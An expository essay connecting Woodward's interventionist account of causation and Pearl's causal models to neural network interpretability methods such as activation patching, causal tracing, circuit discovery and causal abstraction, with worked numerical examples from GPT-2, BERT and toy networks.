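# Woodward's interventionist theory of causation and causal methods in neural network interpretability

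## Woodward's account of causation and Pearl's causal models

Interventionism is a theory of causation on which causes are the things one could in principle use to change their effects. For example, a barometer's reading falls before a storm and so predicts storms well, but it does not cause them, because moving the needle would not change the weather. Low atmospheric pressure produces both the low reading and the storm, and it counts as a cause of the storm because changing the pressure would change the weather. The philosopher James Woodward gave the theory its best-known statement in the book *Making Things Happen* (2003), and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematics of causal models around a closely related idea.

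Researchers use both Woodward's account and Pearl's models to study artificial neural networks. In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, they change numbers inside a running network and see how the output changes. The field takes its name from causal mechanisms, as *Mechanistic?* (2024) points out, so the definition of a cause matters.

### What counts as an intervention

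"Change X and see whether Y changes" will not do as a definition, because there are bad ways of changing X. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that the change should come from the free act of an agent. Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, explains there why freedom does not help. An experimenter can freely decide to look up the atmospheric pressure and set the barometer needle to match it, and then needle and storm stay correlated. What matters is the causal history of the change. Woodward defines an intervention I on X, with respect to a possible effect Y, by four conditions:

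- M1: I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. This excludes a drug trial in which the doctor recommends the drug but patients still decide for themselves, and the healthier ones take it more often.
- M2: I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. This excludes the placebo effect, where the act of giving a drug helps patients recover although the drug itself does nothing.
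- M3: No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X. This excludes the experimenter who sets the needle to match the pressure, since the pressure then causes both the setting and the storm.
- M4: I leaves every other cause of Y at the value it had, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y. This excludes a fertilizer trial in which the treated plants also end up with more water.

*Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) set out an earlier version, which required that I not be correlated with other causes of Y. Woodward's reason was that they might be correlated by coincidence, with no causal link between them.

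X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in the given circumstances. An intervention doesn't require a human agent, so a natural process can be one if it has the right causal history. Omissions can be causes too. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, because watering it would have kept it alive. Philosophers who think causation requires a transfer of energy or momentum from cause to effect have to deny that omissions can be causes.

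An obvious objection is that the definition is circular, because it explains "cause" using conditions that themselves contain the word. Woodward accepts that this rules out reducing causation to something non-causal, but denies that the circle is vicious. To find out whether a change to X was an intervention, one needs to know how the change came about and what else affects Y, but not whether X affects Y. M2 leaves that question open, since it requires that I affect Y only through X *if it affects Y at all*. This seems right, and it fits how experiments work. Researchers who assign patients to a drug by tossing coins assume that the tosses do not themselves affect recovery. Every causal conclusion therefore rests on causal assumptions, so a critic who doubts those assumptions can also doubt the conclusion.

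### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that says how its value depends on its direct causes. Pearl writes the equations as Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ), where Paᵢ stands for the direct causes (the "parents") that the model includes and Uᵢ for the influence of everything the model leaves out. The equations can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each parent to its effect. In the barometer example, the variables are the pressure A, the reading B = f(A), and the storm S = g(A, U).

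In Pearl's causal models, an intervention that sets X to x replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X. The do-operator, do(X = x), denotes this operation. P(Y | x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to be x, whereas P(Y | do(x)) is the probability Y would have if an intervention set X to x.

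Suppose that pressure is low on 20% of days, that the barometer reads low on exactly those days, and that storms occur on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Then the probability of a storm given a low reading is 0.8. Under do(low reading), the reading no longer depends on the pressure, so the probability of a storm is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, the overall frequency of storms.

Two causal models can fit the same observations but predict different effects of an intervention. Woodward's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from the equations Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V. Substituting the first into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The original second equation and the rewritten one fit the same data on X, Y and Z, so someone who only records these variables cannot tell which equation describes the system. In the original model,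 Y is a cause of Z, and an intervention that raises Y by one unit raises Z by c, while in the rewritten model the same intervention has no effect on Z.

Pearl defines the intervention do(X = x) for a whole model and stipulates that all other mechanisms stay undisturbed, including any mechanism that leads from X to Y. Woodward objects that this reintroduces circularity, since the mechanism from X to Y is what one wanted to find out about. His conditions, M1 to M4, describe the process that changes X, relative to a particular pair X and Y, without mentioning the mechanism between them. Pearl and Woodward also measure effects differently. If Y = aX + U, Pearl's causal effect of setting X to x is the whole resulting distribution of Y, which includes the contribution of U. Woodward takes the difference between two settings of X against the same background, (ax + u) − (ax′ + u) = a(x − x′), which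 isolates the contribution of X.

Much of Pearl's work concerns cases in which nobody can intervene. His do-calculus is a set of rules for turning an expression that contains a do-operator into one that does not, where the causal graph allows it, so that researchers can use observational data in place of an experiment. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe it as a bridge between observational data and interventional models. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) write in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate the variables of a neural network "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those of weather, brains or economies. Network researchers therefore use Pearl's models and do-operator but seldom need or use the do-calculus.

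### Total and direct effects

A cause can act by several routes whose effects cancel. Suppose X affects Y both directly and through Z, with Z = 2X and Y = −6X + 3Z. Raising X by one unit directly lowers Y by 6, but it also raises Z by 2, which raises Y by 6. No intervention on X alone will change Y, but there is still a good sense in which X affects Y.

Woodward distinguishes between the total effect of X on Y and its direct effect. The total effect is the change in Y when X changes and everything else responds, and in this example it is zero. The direct effect is the change in Y when X changes while separate interventions hold the variables in between fixed, and here it is −6 per unit. The same problem arises in biology when one gene backs up another. If a second gene switches on as soon as the first stops working, disabling the first leaves the organism looking normal, and a geneticist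 who did only this experiment would conclude that the first gene does nothing. Varying the first gene while keeping the second inactive reveals the first gene's contribution.

### Cartwright on modularity

Holding Z fixed while X changes presupposes modularity, the condition that one can replace an equation of the model without changing the others. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright doubts that causal systems are generally modular. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) attacks a version that requires every effect in a system to have its own cause, which an experimenter could use to change that effect separately. In an ordinary toaster, the rack that holds the bread is bolted to the lever that moves it, so there is no separate cause that moves the rack alone. Cartwright also imagines a bomb sealed so that nobody can reach one part of the mechanism without disturbing all of it, though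 the parts inside surely still act on one another. She argues, crediting Arthur Fine, that defenders of modularity have mistaken a condition that makes causal claims easy to test for a condition for their truth.

In *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, Pearl (2007) replies to a later form of the argument, which uses a carburettor as its example. The shape of one chamber enters into several equations, so changing one equation changes the rest. Pearl answers that overriding a variable does not require changing the parameters behind it. Two falling objects both accelerate at g, and nobody can change g for only one of them, but anyone can catch one and let the other fall. Pearl adds that surgery on equations is a symbolic operation that involves no claim about what an experimenter can physically do.

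The example of the falling objects seems to answer the carburettor example well. It helps less with the sealed bomb, because no one can take hold of the parts inside. An interventionist can only say what *would* happen if someone could reach a single part of the bomb, and must then explain which suppositions of that kind are legitimate.

### Interventions that nobody could carry out

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull in a way that satisfies M1 to M4. For instance, a massive body brought in to shift the moon would also pull on the seas directly, violating M2.

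Woodward distinguishes two ways to respond. A *setting* intervention gives the variable a new value in the equations, regardless of how that value could come about. A *possibility-constrained* intervention must be possible in some substantive sense. It is enough that a well-grounded theory describes the change coherently and lets one work out what would follow, as Newtonian mechanics does for the moon. Woodward does not require the change to be physically possible, since that might rule out interventions on the moon.

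Treating an intervention as merely setting a variable's value is simpler, but it would count some non-causal relationships as causal. The equation that links the moon and the tides can be solved in either direction. If setting a value and calculating were enough, one could "set" the tides, compute a different pull of the moon, and conclude that tides cause the moon's gravity. Woodward credits this point to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*. Requiring interventions to be possible also rules out odd variables, such as one whose values are lizard, kitten and raven, since nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to change a raven into a kitten. Woodward admits that this notion of possibility is not very clear. It will matter again for neural networks, where a researcher can set an activation to any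 value, including values that no input would produce.

### Invariance and explanatory depth

Some causal relationships hold under far more interference than others. Woodward calls a generalization invariant if it continues to hold under some class of interventions on the conditions it mentions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" is not invariant, because putting a penny into the pocket does not turn the penny into a dime. The generalization still holds when the weather changes, but the weather is not a condition it mentions. Woodward argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that invariance comes in degrees, and that a generalization can have exceptions, or hold only within limits, and still be invariant enough to explain something.

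Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, build an account of explanatory depth on this. A generalization explains by answering what-if-things-had-been-different questions, and it explains more deeply when it correctly answers a wider range of them. Their example is a plant whose height depends on water and fertilizer by the equation Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U. The equation may accurately predict the effect of a little more water, but it fails if someone pours a large quantity of water on the plant on the last day of the growing season. A theory of plant physiology would presumably hold in that case too.

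Galileo's law of fall, h = 4.9t² in metres and seconds, works near the surface of the earth but fails on Mars or for drops from very great heights. Newton's laws are deeper because they also cover those cases. They include the planet's mass and radius as variables, while Galileo's law treats them as fixed background. Depth depends on the range of other possible states of the same system that a theory covers, and applying to many different systems is a separate virtue. Depth can conflict with accuracy, because a rough rule fitted to local data sometimes predicts better within its range than the deeper theory does.

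Imbert (2013) proposes measuring depth instead by the range of circumstances that an explanation identifies as making *no* difference to the outcome. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Woodward (1997) already counts it as explanatory to learn that the electric field around a charged wire does not depend on whether the wire is copper or iron.

### A neural network as a causal model

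A neural network fits Pearl's format almost without translation. A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The weights come from training and then stay fixed. The numbers that the network computes on a particular input are its activations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network of this kind as

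H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. These are structural equations. Only X comes from outside, and there is no randomness within, so an input together with an intervention fixes every activation and the output. Setting one unit of H₂ to zero replaces its equation with a constant. Researchers can also copy in the value that the unit took on a different input, which they call activation patching.

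*Finding Alignments* supplies a worked case small enough to follow by hand.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a tiny network whose input is a pair of truth values and whose answer is "true" if its output is above zero. On the input [0, 1], its two hidden activations are −0.34 and 0.94 and its output is −1.2, so the answer is "false". Overwriting the first activation with 1.34 and running the rest of the computation changes the output to 0.48 and the answer to "true".

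Causal models of language models are built the same way but have more parts. Nearly all recent language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector of activations for each token at each layer. Their distinguishing component is the attention head, which moves information between tokens. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* explains that a head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to get a set of attention weights, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. Many heads work in parallel within a layer, and the output of each head at each token can serve as a variable in the causal model. A transformer applies the same learned weights at every token, so its equations share parameters,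 as the carburettor's do. Overwriting one activation doesn't change those learned weights, just as catching one object doesn't change g.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) summarizes the idea as "the compute graph is the causal graph", but cautions that treating a network as a causal system does not imply that the network has learned a causal model of the world or reasons about causes.

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Stefan Buijsman holds that a network, strictly speaking, contains no causes. On this view, a machine learning system is a mathematical object that approximates a function, and software in general is an abstract specification that many machines can carry out. Buijsman grants that a computer running the network goes through a causal process, but thinks that people who ask for explanations want to understand the function rather than the chip.

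The reply is that researchers can manipulate the running computation. Overwriting an activation changes the contents of a computer's memory partway through a run, which changes the results of later steps. Interpretability researchers also want to understand the intermediate steps as well as the function from inputs to outputs, since two networks can compute the same function by different steps. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would not, on its own, explain its behavior in specific contexts.

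This dispute makes less practical difference than one might expect. Buijsman takes the word "cause" out of Woodward's conditions and finds that changes to a network's inputs, training data or internal parts can still meet them. Buijsman also argues that outputs depend on inputs, and not the reverse, because of the link between the abstract system and the machines that run it. This comes close to conceding the point, since setting values in an equation could not establish the direction of dependence.

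A correct causal model of a network is useful only to people who can understand it, and making it understandable is the harder problem. Geiger and colleagues observe that in one sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts, because the weights and activation functions account for everything the network does. But researchers lack a description with fewer, more intelligible variables. To find one, they have to discover which of the network's many activations make a difference to the behavior they care about.

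## Finding causes inside a network by changing its activations

A common way to learn what a network represents is to train a probe, a much simpler model that uses the network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the current word is a noun. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry this information, but the network may not use it, just as a barometer reading predicts the weather without affecting it.

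In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses information about a property by removing that information. They studied BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from their context. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the directions in activation space that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. Deleting many directions will damage a network whatever those directions encode, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and before any deletion it predicted 94% of words correctly.

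| Property removed | Probe accuracy (guessing the commonest label) | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where phrases begin | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

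A probe could detect fairly well where phrases begin, but BERT did no worse without that information. Removing part-of-speech information clearly did hurt its performance. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations mattered too, but that evidence is weak, because the procedure deleted 738 directions and deleting the same number at random did almost as much damage. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property hurt performance. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and only at one layer, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

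Erasing a property shows whether it matters, but not what the network would do if the property had a different value. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) therefore modified the encoded information instead of only removing it. A simpler method is to copy a different value from a run on another input.

### Activation patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word ought to be "Mary". The task is indirect object identification. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, prefers "Mary" to "John" on 99.3% of such sentences. To find the heads responsible, one can use activation patching, here in the version of Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices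 of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

1. Clean run: run the network on the sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Corrupted run: change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John", and run the network again.
3. Patched run: repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one head's output with its saved clean value and let the later layers recompute.
4. Measure how far the patch moved the answer back towards "Mary", then repeat for the other 143 heads.

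The usual metric is the logit difference. A logit is the score that the network gives a candidate next token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is logit(Mary) − logit(John). Zhang and Nanda rescale the effect as

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean answer.

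Setting a head to zero would remove everything it carries, including grammar, but patching is more selective. The two sentences share their grammar, the store and the drink, so a head that deals only with those things has much the same output on both, and patching it changes little. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that patching therefore misses components that don't respond to the difference between the two prompts.

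Wang and colleagues attribute most of the task to 26 heads, which they call a circuit. In its main part, duplicate token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then steer later heads away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

### Why the two directions of patching disagree

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the right answer disappears. This is called noising, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two can give different results. Suppose components A and B feed a component C. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the network answers correctly when C is 1.

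| Patch | If C = A AND B | If C = A OR B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denoise A (A = 1, B = 0) | C stays 0, no effect | C becomes 1, answer restored |
| Noise A (A = 0, B = 1) | C becomes 0, answer lost | C stays 1, no effect |

Denoising alone misses A in the AND circuit, and noising alone misses it in the OR circuit. The AND case shows that an unchanged output after denoising doesn't necessarily mean the relevant information lies elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, interprets it that way.

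Both experiments are sound. For Woodward, X causes Y only relative to given circumstances. Both patches leave B unchanged, as M4 requires, but B was 0 in one run and 1 in the other. We can therefore say how much this head matters only after specifying what the rest of the network is doing.

The usual interpretation is that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behavior, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. It is easy to read too much into "sufficient". Patching a component late in the network can restore the answer even though earlier components matter too, because the patched activation was computed from their clean outputs. Several components can also be sufficient separately. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) took activations from a sound classifier's run on a vacuum cleaner sound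 and patched them into its run on the sound of rain. Patching any one of the first three feed-forward modules was enough to change the answer to "vacuum cleaner".

### What the corrupted prompt and the metric decide

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", patching missed most of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Their explanation is that different corruptions trace different information, and that changing the names highlights where the network processes them.

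Instead of swapping words, researchers can add random noise to the vectors that represent them at the input. Zhang and Nanda found signs that this disrupts the network more generally. The name movers put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary" in clean sentences. With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a word swap (1.04 on the rescaled measure) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into off-distribution states, which are unlike those that ordinary inputs produce, and they recommend word swaps where possible.

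The choice of metric matters most for heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two of these, called negative name movers. After a word swap, the probability of "Mary" is already down to 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads when they measured probability, but found both with logit difference, which has no such lower limit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the network will lower the score of the wrong answer and so look like an improvement. They suggest computing several metrics and trusting logit difference most where the metrics disagree. The network's success rate also depends on how answers are scored. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for GPT-2 small on this task, probably because it counts an answer as right only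 if "Mary" beats every other word and not just "John".

### Mediation analysis and causal tracing

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug might give patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. Researchers would then want to know how much of the drug's effect on the illness goes through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the network's input as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

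Vig et al. (2020) used causal mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 31.5/2.4, or 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1 = 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they used activation patching, keeping "nurse" in the sentence but giving the neuron the value it takes for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

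On sentences that test whom a pronoun refers to, patching 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as patching all 144. The effects of single heads added up to within about 11% of the joint effect across the models and datasets. Vig and colleagues took this as a sign that the heads work mostly independently.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a larger model, GPT-2 XL, recalls facts. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, or MLP, that processes each token's vector separately. In a method they called causal tracing, they added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average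 of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs there accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

The localization looks weaker under other methods. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in the name of a different landmark instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared. Part of the original peak also came from restoring several neighboring MLPs at once, which typically had an effect at least 20% larger than the sum from restoring each one alone. The claim that facts are recalled in the middle layers now seems less secure, though Zhang and Nanda do not say that the results with noise are illusory.

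### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues checked their conclusion by rewriting the weights of one middle-layer MLP so that the network would place the Space Needle in Paris. On a test set of 10,000 factual statements, their edits produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary further training of a single layer reached 99.6%, so the edits' success doesn't by itself confirm that the facts were stored in the MLP they edited.

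*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) directly compared the results of causal tracing and editing. It found that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, and that edits can work well in layers that tracing does not identify. The paper notes that a successful edit at the traced location does not show that the location was necessary or the best one.

The two methods answer different causal questions. Tracing finds activations that restore the original answer after a change to the input has removed it, while editing finds weights that can be changed to produce a new answer. Each layer adds its output to a running sum that later layers read, so an edited layer can add "Paris" to that sum even if "Seattle" originally came from elsewhere. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, in which case a successful edit could not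 show which one does.

### From single heads to circuits

Patching a head affects everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show how the components connect. Head A might influence the output through head B, or it might act directly while B only adjusts the strength of the signal. Path patching distinguishes these cases by sending A's new value to one chosen target while everything else still receives the old value. This resembles Woodward's direct effect because the intermediate heads are held fixed.

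Wang and colleagues found their circuit this way, working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits and found the name movers. Next they looked for heads that change the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. They then looked for the heads that feed into the S-inhibition heads.

GPT-2 small kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was fixed at an average output. If the network finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the network gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" had no such effect. This result is stronger evidence than the 87%, because it does not depend on any choice about how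 to overwrite a head.

But the circuit is incomplete. Disabling all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads took over, a form of compensation called self-repair. Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full network differently, and the largest gap they found was 87% of the original logit difference.

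This work took a great deal of manual effort, and later methods automate parts of it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes two of them. ACDC searches the network's graph with intervention tests, keeping the connections that matter to the behavior. Edge attribution patching ranks the connections by an estimate of their effect, which is much cheaper. The estimate comes from attribution patching, which Cirillo and colleagues write as

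ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂f(x) · (f(x̃) − f(x)),

where M is the metric, f(x) the component's activation on one input and f(x̃) its activation on the other. In words, it is the change in the activation times the gradient of the metric. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components at once, whereas exact patching needs a separate pass for each.

The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose M = max(0, f − 1) and the patch moves f from 0 to 3. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but the true effect is 2. The formula can also underestimate the effect when an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, because small changes then make almost no difference but a large one might. Researchers can re-test the highest-ranked components with exact patching, which removes false alarms but does not recover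 components that the estimate missed.

### Interactions that single patches miss

Exact patching of one component at a time has a related problem, which Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out formally. Let Y(A, B) be the output when component A and the rest of the network B are each in their clean (1) or corrupted (0) state. The interaction is

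INT = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0),

and the noising effect of A equals its denoising effect plus INT. In the AND circuit above, INT is 1, the denoising effect is 0 and the noising effect is 1. In the OR circuit, INT is −1, so a denoising effect of 1 becomes a noising effect of 0.

Real attention heads show both patterns. One name mover in GPT-2 small has the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.575, but an interaction of −2.281 leaves a noising effect of only 0.294. The duplicate token heads have a denoising effect near zero and appear only under noising. When the corruption only swaps the names, rankings of all heads by the two measures correlate at 0.919. When it substitutes three unrelated names, the correlation is 0.509, and only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. The interaction shrinks when the two prompts are similar, which explains why Vig and colleagues, who had changed a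 single pronoun, saw so little of it.

Groups of heads also interact. Corrupting only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit shift the output towards the correct name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong name when it is corrupted.

These results also cast doubt on some benchmarks. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method could do well on them and still miss heads in a real language model.

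Testing components jointly helps to a limited extent. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a network with a known structure and trained a model to predict the effects of untried interventions. Raising the number of pairwise interventions from 4 to 56 cut the prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The method reliably identified redundant pairs, as in an OR circuit, but not pairs whose components contribute something only together. In GPT-2 small, it is feasible to test all 10,296 pairs of heads, but not all 2¹⁴⁴ possible groups.

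### Features and steering vectors

Heads and neurons may also be the wrong variables to intervene on, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts. As Cirillo and colleagues describe it, the autoencoder turns an activation x into a longer list of features, h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs the activation as x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the second term penalizes active features so that only a few respond to any one input.

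Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Like a probe's result, such a label shows only a correlation. To test whether the feature affects the network's output, they change its value, convert the features back into an activation and run the rest of the network. Cirillo and colleagues report that in image generators, multiplying the features for an unwanted concept by a negative number suppresses the concept. They also warn that an autoencoder may have no feature for the concept a researcher is looking for. Because the reconstruction x̂ never matches the original activation x exactly, the fair comparison is with a run that uses the unaltered x̂.

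A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behavior. One example is the average difference between the network's activations on polite text and on rude text. If the outputs become more polite, adding the vector caused the change. This does not show that the network's ordinary politeness depends on the same direction, just as a successful edit does not show where a fact was stored. To test that, researchers would have to remove the direction and check whether politeness falls more than it does when they remove a random one.

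## Testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm

Patching shows which parts of a network matter to a behavior. Researchers often want to test the stronger claim that the network reaches its answers by particular steps. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then add the third to the result, but other procedures would give the same sums.

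To test whether a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two, researchers write that algorithm as a causal model with a variable S for the sum of the first two numbers. On the input [1, 3, 5], S is 4 and the output is 9. On [4, 5, 6], S is 9. Setting S to 9 while the algorithm processes [1, 3, 5] changes its output to 9 + 5 = 14. If some group of neurons in the network plays the role of S, then copying their activations from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] should make the network output 14 as well. Activation patching combined with a matching swap in a proposed algorithm is called an interchange intervention.

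### When an algorithm describes a network

The theory of causal abstraction turns this test into a definition. Let L be the network and H the algorithm, both written as causal models. A function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Run(Lᵢ) is the state that the network ends up in under i. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and making it on the algorithm.

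Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed this condition in 2017. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern developed a stricter version, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of low-level variables and no two groups overlap. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to variables that are spread over shared neurons, and showed that patching, ablation and several other methods are special cases of the extended theory.

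Woodward's theory gives a reason to want the higher-level description. Under a requirement he calls proportionality, an explanation should cite a cause with just enough detail to account for the effect. For example, if a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and it pecks at a scarlet target, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too.

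Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that proportionality as Woodward defined it cannot rank "red rather than not red" above "scarlet rather than cyan", because in both cases each value goes with exactly one outcome. If the cause must also cover every way of producing a peck, the best candidate is something like "it saw red, or got food, or was tickled", which is nearly empty. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionists would also consider such a list a bad explanation, since it doesn't identify which factor one could have changed to prevent the peck. Blanchard seems right about the pigeon, but Franklin-Hall attributes the problem to interventionists letting almost anything count as a variable, which is a much worse problem in neural networks.

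### A network small enough to check by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network for the hierarchical equality task. Psychologists have used other forms of this task to study abstract thought in children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of items, here zeros and ones. The answer is "same" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one. So (0,0,1,1) and (0,1,1,0) are "same", and (0,0,1,0) is "different".

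The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second pair matches, and the answer is "same" if B₁ equals B₂.

The network's first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃),

where ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. Both h₁ and h₂ are zero if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Write a for h₁ + h₂ and b for h₃ + h₄. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output layer combines them with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

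y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b).

An output of zero means "same" and a positive output means "different". The test uses (0,0,1,0) as the base input and (1,0,0,0) as the source, and copies h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run.

| | Base run | Source run | Base run after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| a, b | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
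| Output y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | different | different | same |
| B₁, B₂ in the algorithm | match, mismatch | mismatch, match | mismatch, mismatch |
| Algorithm's answer | different | different | same |

The network and the algorithm give the same output. The swap is a fairly demanding test because both original runs ended in "different". If h₁ and h₂ had carried only the source run's final answer, the network would still have output "different".

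The network's hidden units distinguish (1,0) from (0,1) in the first pair, a detail the algorithm leaves out. This distinction makes no difference to the output, so B₁ is the more proportional cause.

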